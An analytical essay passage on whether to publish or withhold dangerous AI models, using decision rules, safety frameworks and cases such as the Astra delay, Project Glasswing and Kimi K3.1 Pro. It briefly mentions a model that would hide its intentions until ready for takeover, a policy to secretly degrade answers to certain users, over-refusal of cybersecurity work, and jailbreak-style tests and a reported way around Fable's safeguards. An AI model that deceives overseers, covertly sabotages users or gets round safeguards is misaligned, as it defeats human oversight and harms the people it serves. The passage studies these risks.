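### Both rules on one table

Suppose a developer must either publish a model's weights or withhold the model, without knowing which of three worlds it is in. In the misuse-prone world, many people would use the model for mass harm, and defences are weak. In the concentration-prone world, anyone with sole control of the model can use it to seize power. In the resilient world, neither danger is serious. The losses used in this example are invented.

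| Option | Misuse-prone world | Concentration-prone world | Resilient world | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 100 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Withhold | 20 | 80 | 5 | 80 | 70 |

The largest possible loss is 100 from publishing and 80 from withholding, so withholding is the maximin choice. Regret is the difference between an option's loss in a given world and the smallest loss available there. Publishing in a misuse-prone world leads to a loss of 100 when withholding would have led to 20, a regret of 80. Withholding in a concentration-prone world leads to a loss of 80 when publishing would have led to 10, a regret of 70. Withholding has the smaller maximum regret, so it is also the minimax regret choice.

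If the developer raises the 80 to 110, withholding has a higher worst loss than publishing, and withholding's largest regret rises to 100, against 80 for publishing. Both rules now favor publishing, though the developer has changed only its view of how bad a dictatorship is compared with a pandemic, not how likely either world is. These rules need no probabilities, but when each option could end in catastrophe, someone still has to decide which catastrophe is worse.

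Maximin and minimax regret give different results if the worst-case loss from withholding is between 90 and 100. At 95, maximin still picks withholding, because publishing has a worst-case loss of 100. Minimax regret picks publishing, because withholding now has a maximum regret of 85, which is higher than publishing's.

Maximin requires only a ranking of the worst outcomes, while minimax regret also requires their sizes. In the original table, reducing the loss of 100 to 81 leaves all six outcomes in the same order. Withholding is still the maximin choice, but the largest regret from publishing falls to 61, which makes publishing the minimax regret choice. A developer that can rank the harms but can't measure them in a common unit can therefore use maximin but not minimax regret, and it can use neither if the two catastrophes can't be compared at all.

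Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the choice under minimax regret. Suppose the developer could publish its training code along with the weights, with a loss of 150 in the misuse-prone world, a gain of 5 in the concentration-prone world and no loss in the resilient one. This option's maximum regret is 130, which makes it clearly the worst. But the best result in the concentration-prone world is now a gain of 5, so the maximum regret from withholding the weights rises from 70 to 85. That is above the 80 for publishing the weights alone, so the developer now publishes the weights instead of withholding them.

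### When it makes sense to plan for the worst

Few people would use maximin for every decision. In a 1975 critique, the economist John Harsanyi imagined someone with a dull, badly paid job in New York who is offered a much better one in Chicago but would have to fly there. Because the plane might crash, a person following maximin would stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is.

The same problem can arise with the table. Suppose the developer has good evidence that the misuse-prone world has a 1% chance, the concentration-prone world 20% and the resilient world 79%. Publishing then has an expected loss of 3 and withholding has an expected loss of about 20, yet the developer would still withhold under both rules.

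Harsanyi preferred to treat possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one over another. For the three worlds, the average loss is then 36.7 from publishing and 35 from withholding. But the result depends on how the developer divides up the possibilities, so equal probabilities are a poor substitute for evidence. If the developer counts three kinds of resilient world instead of one, with the same losses in each, the averages become 22 and 23, and publishing becomes the better choice.

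Harsanyi was responding to the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to choose the basic principles of a just society. Rawls did not recommend it for ordinary decisions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that maximin is reasonable when people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and could hardly accept some possible outcomes of the other options. Harsanyi's traveller does not meet the first two conditions, since crash rates are well known and the better job matters a great deal.

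The precautionary principle says that a serious threat can justify protective action before the science is certain. Critics often object that strong versions of the principle forbid everything, including doing nothing, which can also be dangerous. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower version that applies only when Rawls's conditions hold and the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

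Release decisions meet the first condition in some fields but not others. Forecasts of a large man-made epidemic differ by a factor of hundreds, and estimates of the chance of a coup are even less certain. Hacking is common enough for researchers to count attacks and measure how quickly organisations repair their systems, so there is less reason to ignore probabilities in that field.

The second condition is harder to meet. Rawls's principles were supposed to guarantee a minimum that people could live with. In the table, withholding guarantees only that the loss will not exceed 80, and a developer would care a great deal about reducing that loss to 10. The third condition holds for publishing, but withholding, which maximin recommends, has an outcome almost as hard to accept.

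Maximin makes more sense when only one option could end in catastrophe. Suppose the developer is small and several rivals already have better models, so withholding causes a harm of only 10 in the concentration-prone world. Publishing could then reduce harm by at most 5 but could increase it by 80. If the developer can't estimate the chance of misuse, withholding is a reasonable precaution. The same reasoning favours publication when a model offers attackers little but would give a government sweeping control if nobody else had it.

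Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic rules out far-fetched outcomes, but it means a developer must know roughly how likely a danger is before using a rule that was supposed to work without probabilities. For instance, a developer that ignores dangers below 1 in 10,000 would count an added 1-in-4,000 chance of a lasting seizure of power but ignore an added 1-in-100,000 chance.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

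Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the strongest argument that the worst case is worse when access is dispersed. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an illustration, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear weapon at home, instead of needing materials that few people can get.

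The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no world authority can solve the most serious global problems. People's motives also vary so much that at least a few would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one.

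The chance that someone uses such a weapon rises with the number of people who have access to it. If each holder has an independent 0.1% chance of using it in a given year, ten holders give about a 1% chance that someone will, and 1,000 holders give a 63% chance. Deterrence might restrain ten governments, but it can't restrain someone who wants to die in the attack.

Bostrom considers stronger global governance and preventive policing, including an imagined system in which everyone wears a device that constantly records what they do. He does not call for building it now, and he acknowledges that such powers could entrench a tyranny. Caplan fears that a totalitarian movement could take over such surveillance, and he rates the risk of lasting totalitarianism highest for a world with only one country.

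Maximin doesn't settle this dispute. It ignores probabilities, so the mere possibility of a black ball counts against dispersed access, just as the mere possibility of a permanent world tyranny counts against the remedy. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Civilisation might recover from losing 15% of its population, about 1.2 billion people today, so someone who cares most about permanence could consider an endless tyranny worse. If the weapon could kill everyone, many people would consider the weapon worse.

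The hypothesis is also a weak guide for a single company. Withholding one model does not end the world's semi-anarchic condition if another company publishes an equally dangerous one next month. Bostrom's argument supports restrictions on every developer, which would need an enforcer with the kind of power Caplan worries about.

### A debate about weapons that favour attackers

The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* applies similar reasoning to AI. Its author, whom a commenter calls Felix, expects advanced AI to make some extremely destructive weapons cheap. Felix thinks defending against all of them will be impossible, because defenders must prepare for every threat, while an attacker can choose the weakest point or release two pandemics at once. The post also argues that training keeps getting cheaper, so the longer governments wait, the harder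 it becomes to control access. Felix concludes that a central authority, probably the United States and China acting together, must control the most dangerous systems and let everyone else use safer versions.

Felix also thinks that life under such a monopoly might be good. AI could make people so productive that supporting everyone in comfort would take only a tiny share of the rulers' wealth. Only a few rulers would have to care slightly about the public, and they could use their own weapons to deter less generous colleagues. Felix would still prefer to guarantee everyone's rights from the start.

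The commenter replies that people also have an urge "to lord it over others", which is often stronger than their altruism. The commenter argues that ordinary people gained political power when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and that they will keep it only if they can still threaten the powerful. The commenter therefore considers cheap weapons that favour attackers a good thing. Felix had pointed out that nuclear weapons protect North Korea from the United States, but the commenter replies that nothing comparable protects North Koreans from their own government.

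As the reply shows, Felix's argument fails in the worst case, where one person controls everything, because generous rulers can protect the public only if several of them hold weapons independently. But a pathogen is a poor substitute for a peasant's gun. It can't be aimed at a tyrant, and it would probably kill more of the tyrant's subjects than of the guards, who would have better protection. The more people who can make one, the more likely someone is to use it for reasons unrelated to liberty.

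Neither writer separates control of the weapons from control of decisions about their use. A few secure facilities could hold the dangerous models while a legislature and courts decide what the operators may do. That might reduce the risk of both worst cases, but only if the operators could not ignore the legislature.

### Capability thresholds as precaution

AI companies already take precautions through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a delay. At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. METR reviewed 12 such policies and found that nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development (cited in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

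A company can apply such a threshold without estimating how many people would misuse the model. But outsiders can't tell how much risk the company accepts. According to the update, many frameworks don't link capabilities to real-world effects, so their limits on risk are often implicit.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before release. A model with Critical capability could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development and must halt development until it has specified adequate ones.

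The High and Critical thresholds affect power concentration differently. In biology, the High threshold requires safeguards against misuse only before outsiders get the model, so the company's staff can use it while everyone else waits, which widens the capability gap. The Critical threshold also restricts the company's own work, which can slow the growth of its lead.

### The Astra delay

OpenAI's most prominent use of the framework involved a model called Astra. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and developing working attacks without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. A White House official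 told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some training and said its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI was responding both to Astra and to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra.

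By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. In testing, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. But the company judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. It reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Other safeguards would have to stop the roughly one in 12 requests that the model did not refuse.

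OpenAI released Astra on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), 27 days after the first announcement. The company used staged access, initially limiting the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI acted before it was sure of the danger, as the precautionary principle recommends. But it never halted all work on Astra, and the framework doesn't specify how much remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic, by contrast, said that August that its own models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, who argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. That is sensible if someone can check whether the standards are reasonable and whether the companies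 have met them.

Competition also limits what one company's precautions can achieve. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It rewrote that policy in February 2026, reasoning that if careful companies stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace.

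OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. A company with no rivals would find it easier to be cautious, but it would also have far more power.

### Whether any threshold covers concentrated power

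OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, but not concentrated power. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

An AI-enabled coup could meet most of these criteria. By an earlier rough estimate, a dictatorship over 100 million people would cost about $400 billion a year in lost output, enough to count as severe. A coup that replaced soldiers and officials with AI would be new, and a regime that nobody could remove would be impossible to remedy. The main difficulty is measuring the danger, because it depends on who controls a model as well as on what the model can do.

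The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July comes closer. One threshold covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields where rapid progress might disrupt the "global balance of power". For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress.

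At that point, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer prevent insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from evading limits on internal use. It can't promise to meet all its industry-wide recommendations alone, but its own plans include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

Anthropic also promises to delay development and release as needed if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it believed it no longer had a significant lead. Such a delay could reduce Anthropic's power by giving rivals time to catch up, although the policy's stated reason for it is to contain catastrophic risk.

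The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, treats the diffusion of power as a benefit of release. The framework has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, but none for concentrated power. Concordia AI and Z.AI leave out systemic risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release worsens these risks more than closed release does. That scope is reasonable for a guide to the dangers of releasing a model, but it means the framework does not consider the dangers of withholding one.

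The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish green models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should suspend the release of red ones. The thresholds are stricter than those for closed models, partly because publication is irreversible. Developers should test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of a model after retraining it. They should also consider how much harm society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year might therefore become acceptable after defences improve.

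Because publishing an AI system can't be undone, there is a case for waiting if a delay does no permanent damage. But if the system's holder could use the delay to entrench its power, the effects of waiting may be irreversible too. A framework that tests only for the dangers of publishing would leave out this risk.

These omissions could spread from company policy into law. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), new legislation increasingly uses the frameworks to hold companies to account. A regulator that checks only whether a company follows its own framework would have no reason to ask whether withholding a model gives the company too much power.

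A threshold for concentrated power could use quantities companies can already estimate, such as how far their internal models are ahead of those available to outsiders, or how few employees could secretly alter a model. Crossing it could trigger outside monitoring or tighter limits on executives, neither of which would give attackers the model. If it required wider access instead, some models would fall under two opposite rules because they also crossed a threshold for misuse, and the company would have to decide which catastrophe was worse.

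## Portfolios of access and staged release

A developer whose model would be dangerous both to publish and to monopolise can combine several release options. It can publish a weak model and restrict a strong one, let hospitals use a model before anyone else, or restrict a model this year and open it next year. Such a combination is a portfolio, like an investor's mix of assets. People torn between moral views can also build a portfolio by dividing their effort, for example between preventing pandemics and preventing dictatorships.

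### When spreading reduces risk

Suppose a company has a 10% chance of losing 100, and can exchange this for two separate 10% chances of losing 50. The expected loss is 10 either way. If the two smaller losses are independent, the chance of losing the full 100 falls to 1%, though the chance of losing something rises to 19%. If they always happen together, the chance of losing 100 is still 10%, so splitting the risk makes no difference.

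The general result uses the standard deviation σ, which measures how far outcomes vary around their average, and the correlation ρ. The correlation is 1 if two losses always rise together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. Splitting evenly between two risks of the same size gives a standard deviation of

σ × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2).

Unrelated risks reduce the variation to 71% of σ. A correlation of 0.8 reduces it only to 95%.

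Publishing and withholding are good candidates for mixing because they do badly in different circumstances. In the earlier table of invented losses, the worst loss was 100 for publishing and 80 for withholding. Suppose staged access has a loss of 45 in the misuse-prone world, 40 in the concentration-prone world and 3 in the resilient one. Its worst loss is then 45, the lowest of the three options, so it is the maximin choice. The smallest losses available in the three worlds are 20, 10 and 0, so staged access has regrets of 25, 30 and 3. Its largest regret is 30, compared with 80 for publishing and 70 for withholding, so it is also the minimax regret choice.

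These figures depend on staged access being better than tossing a coin between publishing and withholding, which would give an average loss of 60 in the misuse-prone world and 45 in the concentration-prone one. Staged access can do better if the developer picks first users who gain a lot from the model and are unlikely to attack anyone.

The advantage of staged access shrinks if both dangers are serious at once. Adding the losses from the first two worlds gives 110 for publishing, 100 for withholding and 85 for staged access. Staged access still has the smallest worst-case loss, but the gap between it and withholding falls from 35 to 15.

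### One open release can undo the rest

If ten developers have equally dangerous models and only one publishes, attackers get everything they need, and the misuse loss is the full 100. The loss depends on the most open developer, however cautious the other nine are, unlike in an investment portfolio, where one bad share in ten loses at most a tenth of the money. The danger grows if each developer decides independently.

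After that release, withholding the other nine developers' models does little to reduce misuse and gives those developers less exclusive power than before. But if the open model arrives six months after theirs, withholding until then gives them time to help defenders.

Stealing the weights has the same effect as publishing them. If a thief could steal them from a developer using staged access, the worst loss under staged access would also be 100, and the largest regret would be 80. Withholding would then be the best choice under both rules, unless the thief could steal an internal model just as easily.

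### The value of keeping a choice open

Publication can't be undone, whereas a developer that withholds a model can usually publish it later. Waiting therefore has option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Suppose publishing is equally likely to bring a net gain of 100 or a net loss of 60, so publishing now is worth 20 on average. A year of testing would show which outcome to expect, but the delay would reduce the gain to 90. A developer that waits, and publishes only if the tests show a net gain, can expect 45, which is 25 more than if it publishes immediately. If it learned nothing during the year and published anyway, it could expect only 15. Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer uses the time to learn something or to reduce the danger.

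The result changes if the model's holders might lock in their power during the year, which would cause a loss of 200 and make later publication pointless. If the probability of this is *q*, waiting is worth 45 × (1 − *q*) − 200 × *q*, which is more than 20 only if *q* is below about 10%.

Staged access preserves much of the developer's flexibility, because the developer can admit more users later or cut off existing ones. However, cutting users off doesn't erase their knowledge of the flaws they have found or undo the products they have built.

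### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic used staged access for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 that the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic gave it to 11 launch partners for defensive work, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, several security companies and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

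Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts on Firefox flaws, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic planned to give defenders a head start. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team that tests for such dangers, expected other companies to have similar models in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*.

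OpenAI had tried something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator it feared people would use to produce fake news. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model nine months after announcing it. The Decoder notes that the feared harms never appeared, probably in part because alternatives were already available. Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI did.

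**What defenders gained.** According to Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (May 22, 2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

When flaws are easy to find, having people to fix them may matter more than having exclusive access to the best model. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and told their volunteer maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, of which they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Meanwhile, companies had used a weaker, publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

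The repairs were still slow in late summer. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months into the project. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. Among findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The ledger covers what Anthropic disclosed to maintainers, so it is a poor measure of what large partners fixed in their own products.

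Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) that Anthropic withholds the details and "just says 'trust us'". There is good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but that doesn't explain why the totals disagree.

By September, according to the report the House chairmen cite, an open model could build attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The head start had lasted about five months, slightly less than Graham's shortest forecast. Large software companies had used it well, but many volunteers had not finished their repairs.

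Anthropic widened access in several steps. On June 2, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. A week later the company released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards. In August it set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported. The price also fell. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) once the free credits ran out, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 for the latest version.

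In October, Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main use | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks and checking flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
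| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

An independent researcher who had no way to join in April could now apply with a passport and a paid account. Anthropic still makes the decisions, though the US government helps review the top tier. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but they must apply to Anthropic again.

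The main criticism of Glasswing is that one company decided who could use the model to protect themselves. In April, Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The German agency had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Politico he found it deeply concerning that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle these risks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that in June the EU's cybersecurity agency was about to become the first EU body with access.

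It was reasonable to choose companies whose software runs on billions of devices, since one fix to that software protects users everywhere. But a European government could fairly ask why an American bank got the model before the government's own security agency did. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work.

The American government then overrode the company's choices. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Amazon told White House officials on June 12 about a way around Fable's safeguards. The White House barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because the rule was too complex to apply. A British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026).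 Being able to withdraw a model helps contain misuse, but it also gives whoever controls the model power over everyone who relies on it.

The Stimson Center argues that restrictions also distract from making software and institutions more resilient. It notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the country's cybersecurity agency for 2027. That cut would weaken defences, but there is no evidence that the AI restrictions led to the proposal. The Stimson Center also concedes that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right because it was the first model of its kind.

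### Tiers, filtered data and later opening

Tiered release sets how open a model is according to how safe it has proved to be. *Beyond the Binary* recommends this approach but notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Giving different users different levels of access also requires a host that can enforce the limits. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them.

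Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, call for a middle option between secrecy and unrestricted release, in which trusted researchers at well-funded public-interest institutions could study the best models without publishing the weights. They argue that current outside evaluations fall short because the companies still decide who gets access and what evaluators may examine. Such institutions would spread knowledge of the models more than the ability to use them, so they would be more useful for exposing abuses of power than for supplying an alternative product.

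**Removing dangerous training data.** A developer can also publish a model after trying to remove its most dangerous knowledge. Moonshot took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. It first offered the model through its own services in October and promised to publish the weights by November 4. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company had found that hacking ability was rising as training continued, partly because of security material in its general data. Moonshot removed security-related data and exercises from two stages of training and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

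Moonshot then tested whether the model could write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

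Without the data removal, the new model would have solved 57.2 percentage points more of the tasks than K3. The removal prevented 9.5 points of that increase, or about a sixth, so the released model is still a strong hacking tool. But it scores below DeepSeek's open model, while the unfiltered version would have scored above it. By this measure, filtering kept the release from pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, which was Moonshot's stated aim.

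This reasoning has the usual weakness of marginal-risk arguments, since K3.1 Pro would have seemed alarming compared with the open models of July. An attacker could also try to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the model, although OpenAI had little success when it tried to improve gpt-oss's hacking ability that way.

Filtering may work better for biology than for hacking. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which developers want their models to keep, whereas most users of a general model never need detailed virology. The people who do need it, including vaccine researchers, could use an unfiltered model under supervision.

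**Publishing after a delay.** A third mixture is to restrict a model for a fixed period and then publish it. Its value depends mainly on how fast defenders work. If they repair half of the remaining flaws every two months, a six-month delay leaves 12.5% of the flaws. If repairing half takes a year, the same delay leaves about 71%.

Announcing the release date in advance keeps a temporary restriction from becoming permanent, but it leaves the developer some what less free to delay, and the developer might learn something alarming just before the date. One compromise is to release on schedule unless an outside body finds a specific danger. The developer could not then extend its own advantage just by saying it needs more time.

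### Waiting for a first incident

Scott Alexander would leave open weights alone until something goes wrong. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that the public resents preparing for disasters but reacts strongly after they happen, as it did after the September 11 attacks and Covid-19. Campaigning early would therefore use up political goodwill and probably fail. He makes an exception for dangers where the first warning would come too late, and thinks AI takeover is one, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He expects criminal hacking to give plenty of warning. He also thinks the possible benefits to freedom justify giving supporters of open weights a chance to show that he is wrong about the danger.

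He acknowledges that a large biological attack might come without a small one first. Suppose small but noticeable attacks happen once a year on average, at random. If AI takes two years to go from slightly improving them to making them vastly more deadly, the chance of at least one warning is 86%. If it takes only six months, the chance is 39%. If governments need three of those months to act, the chance of a warning early enough to help is 22%.

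Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks both more frequent and deadlier. If small attacks happened four times a year, the last figure would rise to 63%, which still leaves more than a one-in-three chance that the warning comes too late.

Recent progress in hacking makes the caveat more serious. Moonshot's scores rose from 33.3% to 81% in about three months, and Anthropic's count of working Firefox attacks rose ninetyfold from one model to the next. Ability in biology may not jump in the same way, because laboratory work is slower and harder to automate.

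Alexander also expects hacking alone to alarm governments into acting. So far the reaction has been milder than he predicted. After the breaches at South Korean banks, the House chairmen recommended limits on Chinese models but also wanted more American open weights. A larger attack might still produce the ban he expects.

His strategy is therefore more convincing for hacking than for biology. Hacking incidents are common, most victims recover, and investigators learn something from each one. A first biological attack might be small, but it might also start a pandemic. A developer could reasonably publish models with moderate hacking ability while refusing to publish any that would substantially help someone make a pathogen.

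### Dividing effort among moral views

Someone who can't decide whether mass death or lost freedom matters more could also divide resources in proportion to their confidence in each view. A foundation with $100 million that gives 60% weight to preventing mass death and 40% to preventing domination could spend $60 million on vaccines and $40 million on courts and independent audits. The two programmes don't interfere with each other.

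Release decisions are harder to divide. A developer can't publish 40% of a dangerous model's weights to satisfy the second view. If it spent 60% of its effort keeping one model closed and 40% publishing an equally dangerous one, the publication would defeat the purpose of keeping the first model closed.

Bargaining can work better than a proportional split. An advocate worried about misuse might care most about keeping virology away from attackers, while one worried about power concentration might care most about giving people a good general model that nobody can switch off. They could agree to publish a general model without the virology and reserve the full version for supervised laboratories. Each would get most of what they wanted, and they wouldn't have to agree on how many deaths are as bad as a loss of freedom.

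The bargain is harder to reach when both advocates care about the same ability. Skill at finding software flaws can help criminals rob a bank and help journalists detect spyware on their phones. The result also depends on what happens if the advocates fail to agree. If the model would stay closed, the advocate for openness has to accept worse terms. Someone must still decide how much weight each view gets.

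### The data a portfolio needs

Investors can estimate correlations from years of prices, but developers have no comparable record of pandemics and coups. They can at least look for a single event that would cause several parts of a portfolio to fail. Fable, a guarded public version, and Mythos, a version for selected users, shared an underlying model and were subject to the same government. One reported flaw in Fable's safeguards therefore took both out of service, although offering two versions had seemed to spread the risk.

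Developers also need to know how fast abilities spread, since that determines how long a restriction is useful. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. An open model reportedly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks about three months later, so defenders who had planned for a full year would have been about nine months late. Companies could publish such forecasts for each ability and later score them against what happened.

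The reliability of safeguards is the easiest of these to test, but the share of dangerous requests that a system blocks can mislead. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of such requests. Together they miss 1% if their errors are unrelated, but 10% if the same tricks defeat both. Even at a 1% miss rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Testers should also measure how long a persistent attacker takes to succeed, and whether the host notices and blocks the account first.

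## Who supplies the estimates and the weights

At present, the developer usually estimates the risks of misuse and power concentration and decides how much each harm matters, although it has a stake in the answer.

### How a stake shifts the answer

A developer that withholds its best model has to judge how dangerous its own lead over everyone else is, and few executives will rate their own company as a likely source of a coup. If it releases the model, it gains customers while strangers bear most of the harm. Lawsuits can't fully correct this, because the damages could far exceed what any company could pay. Even at $1 million a life, a pandemic that killed 30 million people would mean $30 trillion in damages.

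Even a small bias can change the decision. Suppose publishing would add a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack and remove a 1-in-50,000 chance of a dictatorship eight times as bad. Publishing is then better, because the dictatorship risk is equivalent to a 1.6-in-10,000 chance of an attack. If the developer halves its estimate of the dictatorship risk, the equivalent falls to 0.8 in 10,000, and withholding looks better. Experts' estimates differ by much more than a factor of two, so no outsider could show that the lower estimate was dishonest, and the developer might not notice the bias either.

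Commercial pressure can push developers in different directions. In early September, the two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, Anthropic released new versions of its models that would interrupt some users' cybersecurity work about 60% less often, after customers complained about refusals. Around the same time, OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking functions to trusted testers. Outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic had improved its filters or accepted more risk to please customers.

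In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski objects to developers making these decisions, even if they make them well. He discusses an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski complains that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make". Critics of Project Glasswing said much the same about its choice of users.

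### One mistaken developer is enough

Developers with no stake at all would still release dangerous models too often if each decided alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take an action that affects them all. Each estimates the action's value with some random error. If the action is harmful and each person has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is

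1 − (1 − *p*)^N.

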